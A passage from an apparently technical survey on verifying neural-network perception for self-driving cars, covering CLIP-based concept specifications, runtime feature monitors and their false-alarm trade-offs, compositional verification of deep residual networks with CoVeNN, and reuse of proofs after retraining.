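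If the features lack the information a safety requirement depends on, that is itself a safety finding. Suppose the network must never suggest moving left while a car is alongside on the left, but its features are the same whether or not the car is there. Identical features give identical waypoints, so the network can meet the requirement only if it never suggests moving left in such a scene, even when the lane is free. Cheng and colleagues could not prove safety under conditions of this kind, but they expect that more data or a deliberate attack would produce a counterexample.

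The cut therefore has to be late enough that the solver can verify the remaining layers and early enough that the features still contain the information needed to evaluate the property. Moving it closer to the camera recovers information but adds layers to the proof and usually lengthens the feature vector. A backbone shared by several heads may make this tradeoff easier. If one head detects vehicles, the shared features must represent vehicles, so a characterizer for adjacent traffic is more likely to work on those features than on the last layers of a network that outputs only waypoints.

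### Specifications in words

A characterizer needs labelled images for every new property. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with text. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training makes the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

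Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements about an image x. The statement predict(x, c) means that the network assigns x to class c. The statement >(x, con₁, con₂) means that concept con₁ is more strongly present in x than con₂. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". A typical specification is

predict(x, truck) ⟹ >(x, wheels, ears),

which requires that whenever the network outputs "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. The language has no absolute statement that a concept is present. Its hasCon(x, wheels) means that wheels outscore every other concept on a list, normally a list of concepts that don't belong in the image.

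Mangal and colleagues obtain a direction for "metallic" by putting captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" through the text encoder and averaging the resulting vectors. They measure the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine between this average and the image's vector.

That gives concept strengths for CLIP, but they wanted to verify a separate classifier, ResNet18. Including CLIP's large image encoder in the proof would have made the proof far too big, so they fitted a linear map from ResNet18's features to CLIP's. The map takes ResNet18's 512 features w for an image and computes z = Mw + d. They chose the matrix M and vector d to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image, across the training images.

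The verification query then involves only ResNet18's features. The solver looks for a w that meets three conditions:

- every feature lies within a given box;
- "truck" gets the highest score from the head;
- z is more similar to "ears" than to "wheels".

The cosines in the last condition are not linear, but both divide by the length of z, which cancels. With q₁ and q₂ as the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, the condition becomes z·q₂ > z·q₁, which is linear in w. ResNet18's head is a single linear layer, so each query is a linear program, and each took at most a few seconds to solve. The solver also maximises the difference z·q₂ − z·q₁ to show how badly the specification can fail.

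Whether the specification holds can depend on the box, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the map is the identity, the first feature measures wheels and the second ears, and the head outputs "truck" whenever ears minus wheels is at most 0.2. If wheels range over [0.2, 0.9] and ears over [0.1, 0.6], the solver finds a violation of 0.2, for example at wheels 0.3 and ears 0.5. If the ranges shrink to [0.6, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], wheels always exceed ears and the specification holds.

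### What the map has to preserve

The query uses ResNet18's real head, so the "truck" half of the specification is about the original network regardless of the map, while the other half depends entirely on the map. Mangal and colleagues say their verification is sound only for the concepts as CLIP and the map define them.

Their condition for a faithful map is that Mw + d equals CLIP's vector for every image. This is more than a proof needs. Let g be CLIP's vector for an image and e the map's error on it, so that z = g + e. The comparison of wheels with ears comes out the same as in CLIP if

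|e·(q₁ − q₂)| < |g·(q₁ − q₂)|,

that is, if the error along this one direction is smaller than CLIP's own margin. It would have to hold for every image the proof is meant to cover and for every pair of concepts in the specification. CLIP would also have to be right about the image.

Nobody has proved such a bound. On test images, the fitted map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, but this is an average and doesn't limit the error on any single image. Mangal and colleagues also show images where the map is not faithful. In one, ResNet18 mistakes a plane for a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but classifies the mapped features as a ship.

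Whether that disagreement is a fault depends on the purpose of the specification. If the purpose is to check that ResNet18 predicts "truck" for sensible reasons, the map should preserve what ResNet18's features contain, including mistakes. But a driving requirement such as "if there is a pedestrian, brake" has the concept in its condition, so the map must reflect what is actually in the image. If the backbone misses the pedestrian, the mapped features probably will too, and the proof will not cover that image, as with a characterizer. Con_spec can express such requirements, but the reported results are for specifications that start from the predicted class.

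### Results on ResNet18

The test data came from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as truck and cat, with labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing relevant with irrelevant attributes for each class gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. They attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

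The experiments used three kinds of box for each class. The largest contained the features of every image that the network assigned to the class, and the second contained only the features of images it classified correctly. For the third kind, the images were split into groups with similar neuron patterns and each group got its own box, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Violations decreased as the boxes got smaller. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes satisfied every specification, but each of these contained a single feature vector, so verifying it amounted to testing one point.

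Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as in local robustness. The properties mostly did not hold on the boxes tested here, and the paper attributes many of the violations to feature vectors that no real image would produce. This is the same problem with loose feature sets as before. Natural-language concepts usefully make the properties easy to state, but they do not solve this problem.

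### Work since 2024

Later studies mostly use concepts to find faults instead of proving their absence. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same ResNet18 and the same kind of map to investigate which part of the network caused its errors. If CLIP's classifier gets the right answer from the mapped features, they contained the necessary information and the fault is in the head. Otherwise, the fault is probably in the encoder, meaning the layers before the head. Of 145 images that the ResNet18 misclassified but CLIP classified correctly, they attributed 84 errors to the head and 61 to the encoder.

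On those figures, a proof about the head could not address about 40% of the errors. The split is rough. When Hu and colleagues deliberately damaged one late block of the encoder, their method still attributed 3,064 of the 4,247 errors to the head. For images altered by a standard attack, it attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder.

*CAFD* (2026) also uses CLIP concepts for fault detection. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) attacks concept-based properties to remove shortcuts a network has learned.

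Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, come closest to the original aim. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that determine a prediction. They erase concepts from an image's CLIP vector, map the result back into the original network and run its head. CLIP's image and text vectors are known to occupy separate regions of the space, so Canizales and colleagues subtract the average image vector and the average text vector before comparing images with text. Mangal and colleagues compared the raw vectors, so a fixed offset could bias the comparison towards "wheels" over "ears" whatever the image showed.

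Their checks suggest that the map's quality varies a good deal between networks. They measured a concept's strength in the original features and again after mapping to CLIP and back. For one test concept, the strength fell from 0.77 to 0.65 on ResNet18, and from 0.99 to 0.44 on VGG19, an older classifier. The drop is probably larger on VGG19 because its 4,096 features have to fit into CLIP's 512.

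Showing that a set of concepts is enough to fix a prediction would mean trying every combination of the remaining concepts, which is about 2^290 combinations for a vocabulary of 300 words. Canizales and colleagues try only one combination, with all the remaining concepts erased, and assume that restoring a concept never changes the prediction. In their tests, the prediction stayed the same after such restorations between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and the class. Their sufficient sets are therefore well-supported explanations, but a verifier could not accept them as proofs.

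## Checking at runtime that the proof's assumption holds

The proofs about the Audi network cover only images whose feature vectors lie in the fitted set S̃. Nobody can show in advance that every image from the road will meet this condition, but a computer in the car can check each frame, because the network has to compute the feature vector anyway. Cheng and colleagues accept the proofs only if a runtime monitor makes this check.

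### What a silent monitor guarantees

The monitor raises an alarm whenever f(x) lies outside S̃, and the solver has already shown that no vector v in S̃ has both c(v) = 1 and a forbidden output g(v). Together, these facts give a statement about every image:

> If c reports a right bend and the network's output is forbidden, the monitor raises an alarm.

If the monitor raises no alarm, then f(x) lies in S̃, so the solver's result applies and the output cannot be forbidden while c detects a right bend. This argument doesn't depend on the training data, so it also holds when the input is random noise or comes from a mud-covered lens. But the monitor must test for the same set that the solver searched, or a subset of it.

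The output can be wrong even when there is no alarm. The network could steer straight ahead on a right bend, since nobody proved that it never does, or steer far left on a bend that c fails to recognise. An alarm can also occur when the output is harmless. In the two-neuron steering example, the vector (0.05, 0.1) lies outside the recorded box, but its steering value is a harmless −0.05.

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond to it. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, mention handing control to a less capable but safe system or to a human operator, or switching to a fail-safe mode. The car must also respond in time. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that the car keeps moving between the error and the alarm. The car in the earlier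 braking example travels at 15 metres per second, needs 15 metres to stop and should start braking at 20 metres. At ten frames per second it covers 1.5 metres per frame, so the alarm can come at most three frames late. A membership check needs only the current frame, but waiting for several alarms in a row to avoid reacting to isolated ones quickly uses up this margin.

### Ranges, differences and clusters

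The simplest monitor stores the box of recorded minima and maxima, usually with a small margin on both sides. On the road, it makes two comparisons per neuron and raises an alarm if any value is out of range. It can also check that the differences between neighbouring neurons stay within their recorded ranges. Each added condition shrinks the set the proof must cover, which may make the proof easier but may also cause more alarms.

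The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues also describes monitors with a separate box for each cluster of feature vectors, as in the text experiments. Such a monitor raises no alarm if the current vector lies in at least one box. To prove the property, the solver runs one query per box, and the property holds for all the boxes if every query succeeds.

The tutorial also describes monitors that raise an alarm only when more than a certain number of neurons are out of range. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor then accepts vectors outside the box, which the solver never searched and the proof doesn't cover. If steering is a weighted sum of the features, even one neuron with a nonzero weight and no limits can produce any steering value.

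### On-off patterns

Some monitors record only whether each neuron is active. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) build such a monitor for image classifiers in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they mark every neuron in one ReLU layer near the output as 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise, then store the resulting pattern in a set for that class. During operation, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the set for the class the network predicts.

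These sets can be very large, so the monitor stores each one as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answers. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. Diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most affect the class score.

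A new image's pattern may differ from every stored pattern in one or two neurons. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one, meaning the number of positions in which the two differ. If the only stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of one adds 101, 011 and 000. With 21 neurons, there are about 2.1 million possible patterns. If one is stored, the monitor accepts 22 patterns at a tolerance of one, 232 at two and 1,562 at three.

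An on-off monitor alone cannot complete a proof over a box. In the steering example, both neurons are above zero in all three training vectors, so the only stored pattern is 11. The vector (0.9, 0.2) gives a forbidden steering value of 0.7, but the monitor would not flag it because it has the same pattern. With only the pattern check, the solver would have to search every vector with a stored pattern, including arbitrarily large ones. If a box check runs as well, the solver needs to search only the vectors in the box that have a stored pattern.

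### Stop signs and false alarms

The traffic-sign experiment in the 2018 paper is old, but it shows clearly what happens as a monitor becomes more tolerant. The network distinguished 43 types of German traffic sign and misclassified 3.27% of the validation images. Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign only, using 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer. With zero tolerance, it flagged 32.92% of the images, about ten times the network's overall error rate. The published percentages match whole numbers of images out of 240:

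| Hamming tolerance | Images flagged | Misclassified images among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 (32.92%) | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 (7.08%) | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 (4.58%) | 6 | 5 |

Raising the tolerance from zero to three removed 66 of the 71 false alarms, but the monitor also stopped detecting two of the eight errors it had caught. The study does not report how many errors the monitor missed at any setting, so this apparently good trade-off is hard to judge. The number of missed errors can't be calculated from the 3.27% figure, which covers all 43 types of sign.

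The same paper's experiment on handwritten digits had a monitor for every class, so the share of errors caught can be measured. At zero tolerance, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images and caught about 69% of the network's errors. Raising the tolerance to two removed most of the false alarms, with only 0.6% of images flagged, but the monitor then caught only about 16% of the errors.

A conditional proof makes it harder to choose the set of values the monitor accepts, because the solver has to search the whole set. Some networks may have no set that is both large enough to avoid constant alarms and small enough for the proof to succeed.

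### Widening the set by a provable margin

Many false alarms come from images that hardly differ from the training data. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* reports that small changes in daylight triggered false alarms on a laboratory race track. It gives 1% of frames as an example of an unacceptable false-alarm rate. At ten frames per second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

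The paper's remedy is to store a range for each training image instead of a single feature vector. Engineers choose a limit Δ and compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron at the cut that hold whenever each pixel value changes by at most Δ. Range arithmetic is enough to compute these bounds. A box monitor then records the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over all training images. In an on-off monitor, a neuron whose range crosses the threshold gets the entry "either". For example, if a neuron has the value 0.3 for a training image but could fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.7 after a permitted change, the monitor accepts both 0 and 1 for that neuron.

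This construction guarantees that an image never triggers an alarm if each of its pixel values is within Δ of the corresponding value in some training image. If the solver also proves the property over the widened set, the network gives no forbidden output on any such image that c classifies as showing a right bend. This second guarantee holds even without the monitor.

The guarantee does not limit the false-alarm rate on the road, because most road images are not within a few brightness steps of a training image. Engineers can apply Δ at an inner layer instead of the pixels, which gives tighter bounds, but then "similar" means similar in that layer's features.

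On the race track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, or from about one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds at ten frames per second. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as well as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also raised few warnings when conditions had changed. These results are preliminary and come from one laboratory, and the paper gives no detection rates.

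### Monitors that are neural networks

A monitor that uses a box or a table of patterns is simple enough for an engineer to check by reading the code. Other monitors are trained networks that score how familiar an image looks. Small pixel changes can raise that score, so a safety argument that relies on such a monitor must also include a proof about the monitor.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, keep this second proof small. "Out-of-distribution" data are inputs of a different kind from the training data. A small discriminator with five convolutional layers estimates the probability p(x) that image x is of the familiar kind. A separate classifier, which can be of any size and needs no proof, gives a probability q(y|x) to each of K classes. The combined output is

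P(y|x) = p(x) · q(y|x) + (1 − p(x))/K.

If p(x) is close to 0, every class gets a probability of about 1/K, so the system expresses no preference. Because q(y|x) can never exceed 1,

P(y|x) ≤ 1/K + p(x) · (K − 1)/K.

The classifier does not appear on the right-hand side, so an upper bound on p is enough to bound the confidence of the whole system. Suppose there are ten classes and a verifier proves that p is at most 0.2 for every small change to an unfamiliar image. The combined confidence is then at most 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 for all of them, even if the classifier is completely sure of a wrong answer. A car that ignores classifications with less than 50% confidence would therefore ignore the classification of every such changed image.

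In one experiment, the classifier distinguished nine kinds of animal, and photographs of cars served as unfamiliar images. It classified 97.25% of the animals correctly, compared with 96.34% for an ordinary network. When Meinke and colleagues paired animal photographs with car photographs, the system was more confident about the animal in 99.9% of pairs. They then allowed the worst possible change to the car photograph, with each colour value shifting by up to 0.01, or about two and a half steps out of 255. They proved that the system would still be more confident about the animal in at least 65.7% of pairs, whereas attacks reduced the ordinary network's figure to 0.1%.

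The bound is useful only where the discriminator works. If the discriminator gives an unfamiliar image p = 0.95, the confidence limit is 0.955, which excludes almost nothing. The bound also doesn't show that the classifier is right about familiar images. The results were much weaker with a fixed alarm threshold, which a practical monitor needs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, neither this method nor any other at the time could give a useful guarantee on how many altered unfamiliar images would be accepted.

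This discriminator takes pixels as input, so a high p(x) doesn't establish that f(x) lies in S̃. A small learned monitor that takes the feature vector as input could help more with the proof about the last layers, because engineers could add it to the solver's query alongside c. The solver would then search only the vectors that the monitor accepts.

### Wrong outputs with ordinary features

A feature monitor cannot distinguish two scenes if the backbone gives them the same features, as with the pedestrian in dark clothing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that we should expect this, because training a network to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what separates a truck from a dog.

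Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature monitor, which measures the distance to the typical features of each class, scored 0.537 at recognising the dogs as new. This score, the AUROC, is the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images from four larger networks. Even with the unfair advantage of training on unfamiliar images, it could not fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for feature-based methods, which may be slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better.

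A monitor for a car needs to detect missed objects more than new kinds of object, and the results for missed objects are no better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch tested monitors on YOLOv8, a recent object detector, using everyday photographs of people (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026). Three monitors that flag unusual features rejected the images they rated as unsafe, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of the images on which the detector had missed nobody. The monitors barely helped. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of images and between 65.1% and 65.5% in the images that remained. The photographs were similar to the training data, and the detector's failures on them mostly did not look unusual.

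Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a clustered box monitor on a network that finds the runway in synthetic landing images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors and rejected about 8% of the images that the network handled correctly. Under heavy artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, but the monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. This may be partly because the monitor examines the features behind each detected box, so it has nothing to examine when the network detects no runway.

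One reply is that a conditional proof isn't meant to catch every error. When c's output indicates the relevant condition, the system still can't produce the forbidden output without raising an alarm, even if the features are ordinary. This is a good defence of the theorem, but the guarantee helps passengers only if the forbidden outputs include the dangerous ones.

Monitors can also be trained on actual failures. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one that compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. The figure was 69.1% for a network trained on the same failure labels but given only DINO's features, so the labels alone don't explain the gain. The gain was much smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Using it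 also requires running DINO alongside the detector, and nobody has proved anything about the monitor's behaviour.

Training on failures has worked less well on driving data. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving scenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This happened in 15% of the test frames. Their best monitor used summary statistics of the detector's inner layers over four successive frames and reached an AUROC of 0.704, versus 0.686 with a single frame. To catch 95% of the failures, it had to flag 75.9% of the good frames, so it would raise an alarm on almost four frames in five. When set to catch 50% of the failures, it still flagged 23.9% of the good frames.

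Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from early and middle layers, and the latest layer they tried was the weakest. A proof needs a late cut to keep the verified part small, so the layer that suits the proof may be a poor one for detecting errors. A car can run both the membership test at the cut and a failure predictor on an earlier layer. Adding alarms never invalidates the conditional proof, which requires only that the monitor raise an alarm whenever f(x) is outside S̃.

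But combining monitors also combines their false alarms. Dario and colleagues added two checks to their box monitor, one on whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the ODD and one on basic image properties such as brightness. Together, the three caught about 48% of the network's errors, more than twice as many as the box alone. They also rejected about 39% of the images on which the network was right, and Dario and colleagues conclude that a safety-critical system could not operate with so many interruptions.

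## Proving a deep network one piece at a time

A proof about the last layers doesn't cover the backbone, and a runtime monitor can only warn that the proof doesn't apply to the current image. If engineers also verify the early layers, they need no assumption about feature vectors, and the result covers every image in the chosen input set. However, the leading verifiers ran out of memory on residual networks with more than nine blocks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, a tool that cuts the network into subnetworks and runs an existing verifier on each in turn, so only one subnetwork at a time has to fit into memory.

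### Choosing the cuts

A cut must separate the network's input from its output, so that everything the later part uses passes through it. In a plain chain of layers, any gap between two layers works. Residual networks are more restrictive because a shortcut runs around each block. A cut through the middle of a block crosses both the intermediate values on the main path and the values on the shortcut, and the condition at the cut would have to bound both. Between blocks, the network has already added the two together, so the cut crosses only one set of values.

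CoVeNN chooses cuts automatically. Where possible, it cuts at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle the resulting subnetworks well, and at places where few neurons cross the cut, because each one needs its own limits. It also cuts as late as possible and makes each piece as large as the verifier can manage, since every additional cut loses some precision. With these rules, it divided a 110-layer residual network into three pieces and networks of 38 and 56 layers into two each.

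Duong and colleagues tested only residual networks and autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, so the code is a natural place to cut. Many object detectors would be harder to divide. YOLOv5s, the detector in SMIRK, sends features from several depths directly to much later layers, so a cut through its middle would cross several sets of values.

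### Finding limits that both halves can prove

CoVeNN first computes coarse bounds on the outputs of the first piece, uses them as the input set for the second, and continues through the last piece. If the final bounds prove the goal, it stops. Otherwise, it tries to tighten the bounds between pieces.

For example, the inputs of the toy network from the first section satisfy −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the goal is to prove y₁ > y₂. The coarse bounds on the two neurons at the cut are ±5 and ±10, which are too loose to prove it.

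CoVeNN then searches for the extreme values that really occur. It uses gradient descent to adjust the inputs, once to make a neuron's value as low as possible and once to make it as high as possible. In the example this gives ±2 and ±4. The search can miss the true extremes, so these limits are probably too tight. CoVeNN therefore picks a candidate between the sampled and the coarse limits. For an upper limit, the formula is

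U = U_sampled + F · (U_coarse − U_sampled),

where F is a number between 0 and 1. Lower limits work the same way. With F = 1/3, the candidate would be ±3 and ±6. The published example continues with ±3 and ±5, which doesn't quite fit the formula, but the next steps work the same way.

The verifier now tries to prove that the first neuron, n₁, is at least −3. It fails, but it does prove that n₁ − (−3) is at least −1, so n₁ is at least −4. For the second neuron, it proves a lower limit of −7 instead of the candidate −5. The upper limits loosen by the same amounts. A failed attempt therefore still produces proved limits, here ±4 and ±7, which are tighter than the coarse ones. CoVeNN passes them to the second half as its input set, and the verifier proves y₁ > y₂.

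Tightening every neuron in a real network would take too long, so CoVeNN tightens only the neurons with the widest ranges, 128 per round in its best configuration. It stops without a proof after four rounds or an hour. With 64 neurons per round it proved fewer properties because the ranges stayed too wide, and with 256 it ran out of time more often. The choice of F made little difference.

### Results on networks of up to 110 layers

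Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. The properties for the residual networks were local robustness properties around CIFAR-10 photographs, while those for the autoencoders required the reconstruction to stay close to the original photograph under every small change to the input. The table gives the number of properties proved, with NeuralSAT as the verifier inside CoVeNN.

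| Network | Layers | Parameters | CoVeNN | CoVeNN without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 230,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
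| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 348,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 706,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 140) | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

CoVeNN proved almost seven times as many properties as the better of the two verifiers did alone. On the smallest residual network it made no cuts, so it did no better than NeuralSAT.

The version without refinement stops after the first pass of coarse bounds. On the 110-layer network, this was enough for all 13 proofs, so cutting alone accounts for the gain there. On the 56-layer network, refinement raised the number of proofs from 9 to 18, although it narrowed the ranges of only 6% of the neurons, by about 5%. Almost all of the autoencoder proofs needed refinement. On the deep autoencoder, 15 of the 20 attempts ran out of time during refinement.

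Networks with more layers did not always have fewer proofs, as the results for the 38-layer and 56-layer networks show. The properties were random, and how hard each one is to prove depends on the photograph and on how much change the property permits.

A CoVeNN proof depends on the verifier used for each piece, and a false result for any piece can invalidate the whole proof. This is a concern with NeuralSAT, which gave many wrong or unsupported answers in the 2026 verification contest. With α,β-CROWN in place of NeuralSAT, CoVeNN proved only 59 of the 140 properties, mostly because α,β-CROWN doesn't fully support a type of layer that the autoencoders use. But on the 110-layer network, CoVeNN proved the same 13 properties with either verifier, which is some reassurance about its most striking result.

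SMIRK's detector still has about ten times as many parameters as that network, and its camera frames have about 350 times as many pixels. The proofs also cover only small changes to individual photographs, unlike the conditional proofs about the Audi network.

### What a box at the cut loses

CoVeNN's condition at a cut is a box, so it doesn't capture how neurons vary together. In the three-neuron network from the first section, a = x + 2, b = x + 1 and y = a − b, for x between −1 and 1. If CoVeNN cuts this network after the first layer, the tightest correct box has a in [1, 3] and b in [0, 2]. That box contains the point a = 1, b = 2, where y is −1, so CoVeNN can't use it to prove that y is at least 0. Refinement can't help, because all four limits are already exact.

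A verifier working on the whole network can solve this problem by splitting the input range at zero and following each half to the output. Splitting inside the first piece doesn't help CoVeNN, because CoVeNN merges the results into one box at the cut, and that box is the same as it would be without the split. The merging also helps save memory, since the next piece starts from a single box no matter how many cases the previous piece was split into.

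The same point explains why CoVeNN answers "unknown" when it fails, instead of giving a counterexample. The verifier may find that a = 1, b = 2 violates the goal of the second half, even though no x produces those values. A real counterexample would be an input to the whole network that leads to the violation, and CoVeNN doesn't search for one. No tool in the study proved 42 of the 140 properties, and some of these may be false. Engineers can still look for counterexamples by attacking the whole network, since running a network takes far less memory than verifying it. Duong and colleagues suggest using failed proofs of this kind to decide which limits to tighten next.

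### Conditions learned from on-off patterns

CoVeNN computes new conditions for every property. In the older *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) learn conditions from data and can use one condition for several properties. They look for a pattern σ of active and inactive neurons in one layer that guarantees a desired output B. To prove that every input in a set A leads to B, they prove that A implies σ on the early layers and that σ implies B on the later ones.

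They find σ by running many inputs through the network and recording which neurons in the layer are active and whether the output satisfies B. A decision tree trained on these records gives candidate patterns, such as "neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive". A solver then checks whether each pattern implies B. If it finds a counterexample, they strengthen the pattern by also fixing every neuron that had the same status in all the recorded inputs matching the pattern. If that fails too, they fix the whole layer to the pattern of a single input, and discard the candidate if the solver can't prove that either.

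The main test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and its inputs are measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, not camera images. One property requires the output "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distant aircraft. Reluplex, an early verifier, took 31 minutes to prove it directly. With a pattern at the fifth layer, the two partial proofs took seven minutes in total, but only after the pattern had grown to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

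The tree selected the same pattern for two harder properties, but the pattern matched only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in one set and 256 of the 441 in the other. So Gopinath and colleagues divided the problem further, using patterns that fix the status of every neuron in the layers up to the fifth. Such a pattern keeps the relations between neurons that a box loses, because a ReLU network computes a single linear function once the status of every neuron is fixed. But each pattern covers few inputs, so there are many cases. They ran these in parallel, and the longest job took 2 hours 10 minutes for a property that Reluplex could not prove directly in 12 hours. For the other property, the longest took 1 hour 30 minutes, compared with 5 hours for the direct proof. These times don't measure the total work across all the parallel jobs, and current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex,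 so the savings may not carry over.

The method now exists as a tool, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extends it to patterns with numerical thresholds, such as "neuron 7 is at most 1388.8". On a small classifier of handwritten digits, a solver proved one such rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the proof covers only a box around the 4,332 training images that match the rule. The solver only partly proved an on-off rule for the digit 2. In 20 minutes, it ruled out confusion with six of the other nine digits and timed out on the rest.

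They also extracted rules from CLIP, a large image-and-text model, to predict whether it would classify a photograph of a car or truck correctly. One layer produces 263,168 values per image, and the tool had only 497 images. With so many values, a decision tree can easily find patterns that fit the training images by chance. The best rule for correct classifications was right on every training image it matched but on only 67% of the test images it matched. They did not try to prove these rules, and a rule that fails on a third of the test images it matches cannot be proved.

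### Reusing proofs after retraining

Driving networks change often. Engineers retrain them when new data reveal a weakness and extend the input set when a monitor reports images outside it. Repeating the whole proof each time can take a lot of computation. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* shows how to reuse parts of an earlier proof.

Suppose the old proof established a chain of sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, where each layer maps every point of one set into the next, and Sₙ contains only safe outputs. If engineers change only the early layers, they only need to prove that the new layers still map the input set into the stored set after the last changed layer, because the rest of the proof still holds. This proof is stronger than the check for a safety head on a retrained backbone, which only tested the new backbone on recorded data.

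If retraining changes every layer, each new layer must map its stored set into the next layer's stored set. These checks are small and independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, engineers compute a larger set for that layer and propagate it through the following layers until the result fits inside a stored set again. In the worst case it never does, and they have to verify the whole network again.

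Loose bounds make a proof easier to reuse. Cheng and Yan give an example of a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, where the old proof limits a neuron in the second layer to 12. When they raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1, range arithmetic gives a maximum of 12.4, which seems to break the proof. An exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old limit still holds and no later layer needs checking. The old limit was loose because range arithmetic combined the maximums of two first-layer neurons, which no single input can produce together. A tighter stored set might have helped to prove the original property, but it would have left less room for later changes.

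When the input set grows, a Lipschitz constant offers another way to show that the property still holds. Suppose the constant is 100, every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, and the old outputs lie between 1 and 8. Each new output differs from an old one by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the new outputs lie between −1 and 10. If every output between −10 and 10 is safe, the property still holds. Most deep networks have such large constants that this works only for very small extensions of the input set.

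The experiment with the one-tenth-scale car covered both kinds of change. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and outputs the horizontal position of the next waypoint. Rechecking took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original verification time after the input set was extended, and between 4% and 38% after retraining, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks for retraining. However, Cheng and Yan kept the convolution layers fixed during retraining and verified only the layers after them, so the experiment did not test whether retrained convolution layers still map images into the old set.

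The limits that CoVeNN proves at its cuts could also serve as stored sets, although Duong and colleagues did not try this. Each robustness property has its own input set and therefore its own limits at every cut, so a network with proofs for a thousand photographs would need a thousand checks on each changed piece.

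## Combining learned detectors with provable geometric steps

CoVeNN and similar tools try to prove properties of the network's own layers. Engineers can also leave the network unproved and use it only to recognise objects or points in the image, then compute the final estimate from these with ordinary geometry. The geometric step is simple enough to prove completely. If the network's error stays within a stated limit, the final estimate is correct to within a margin that engineers can calculate. That limit is still an assumption, so the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that the network stays within it.

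### Enlarging a detected box

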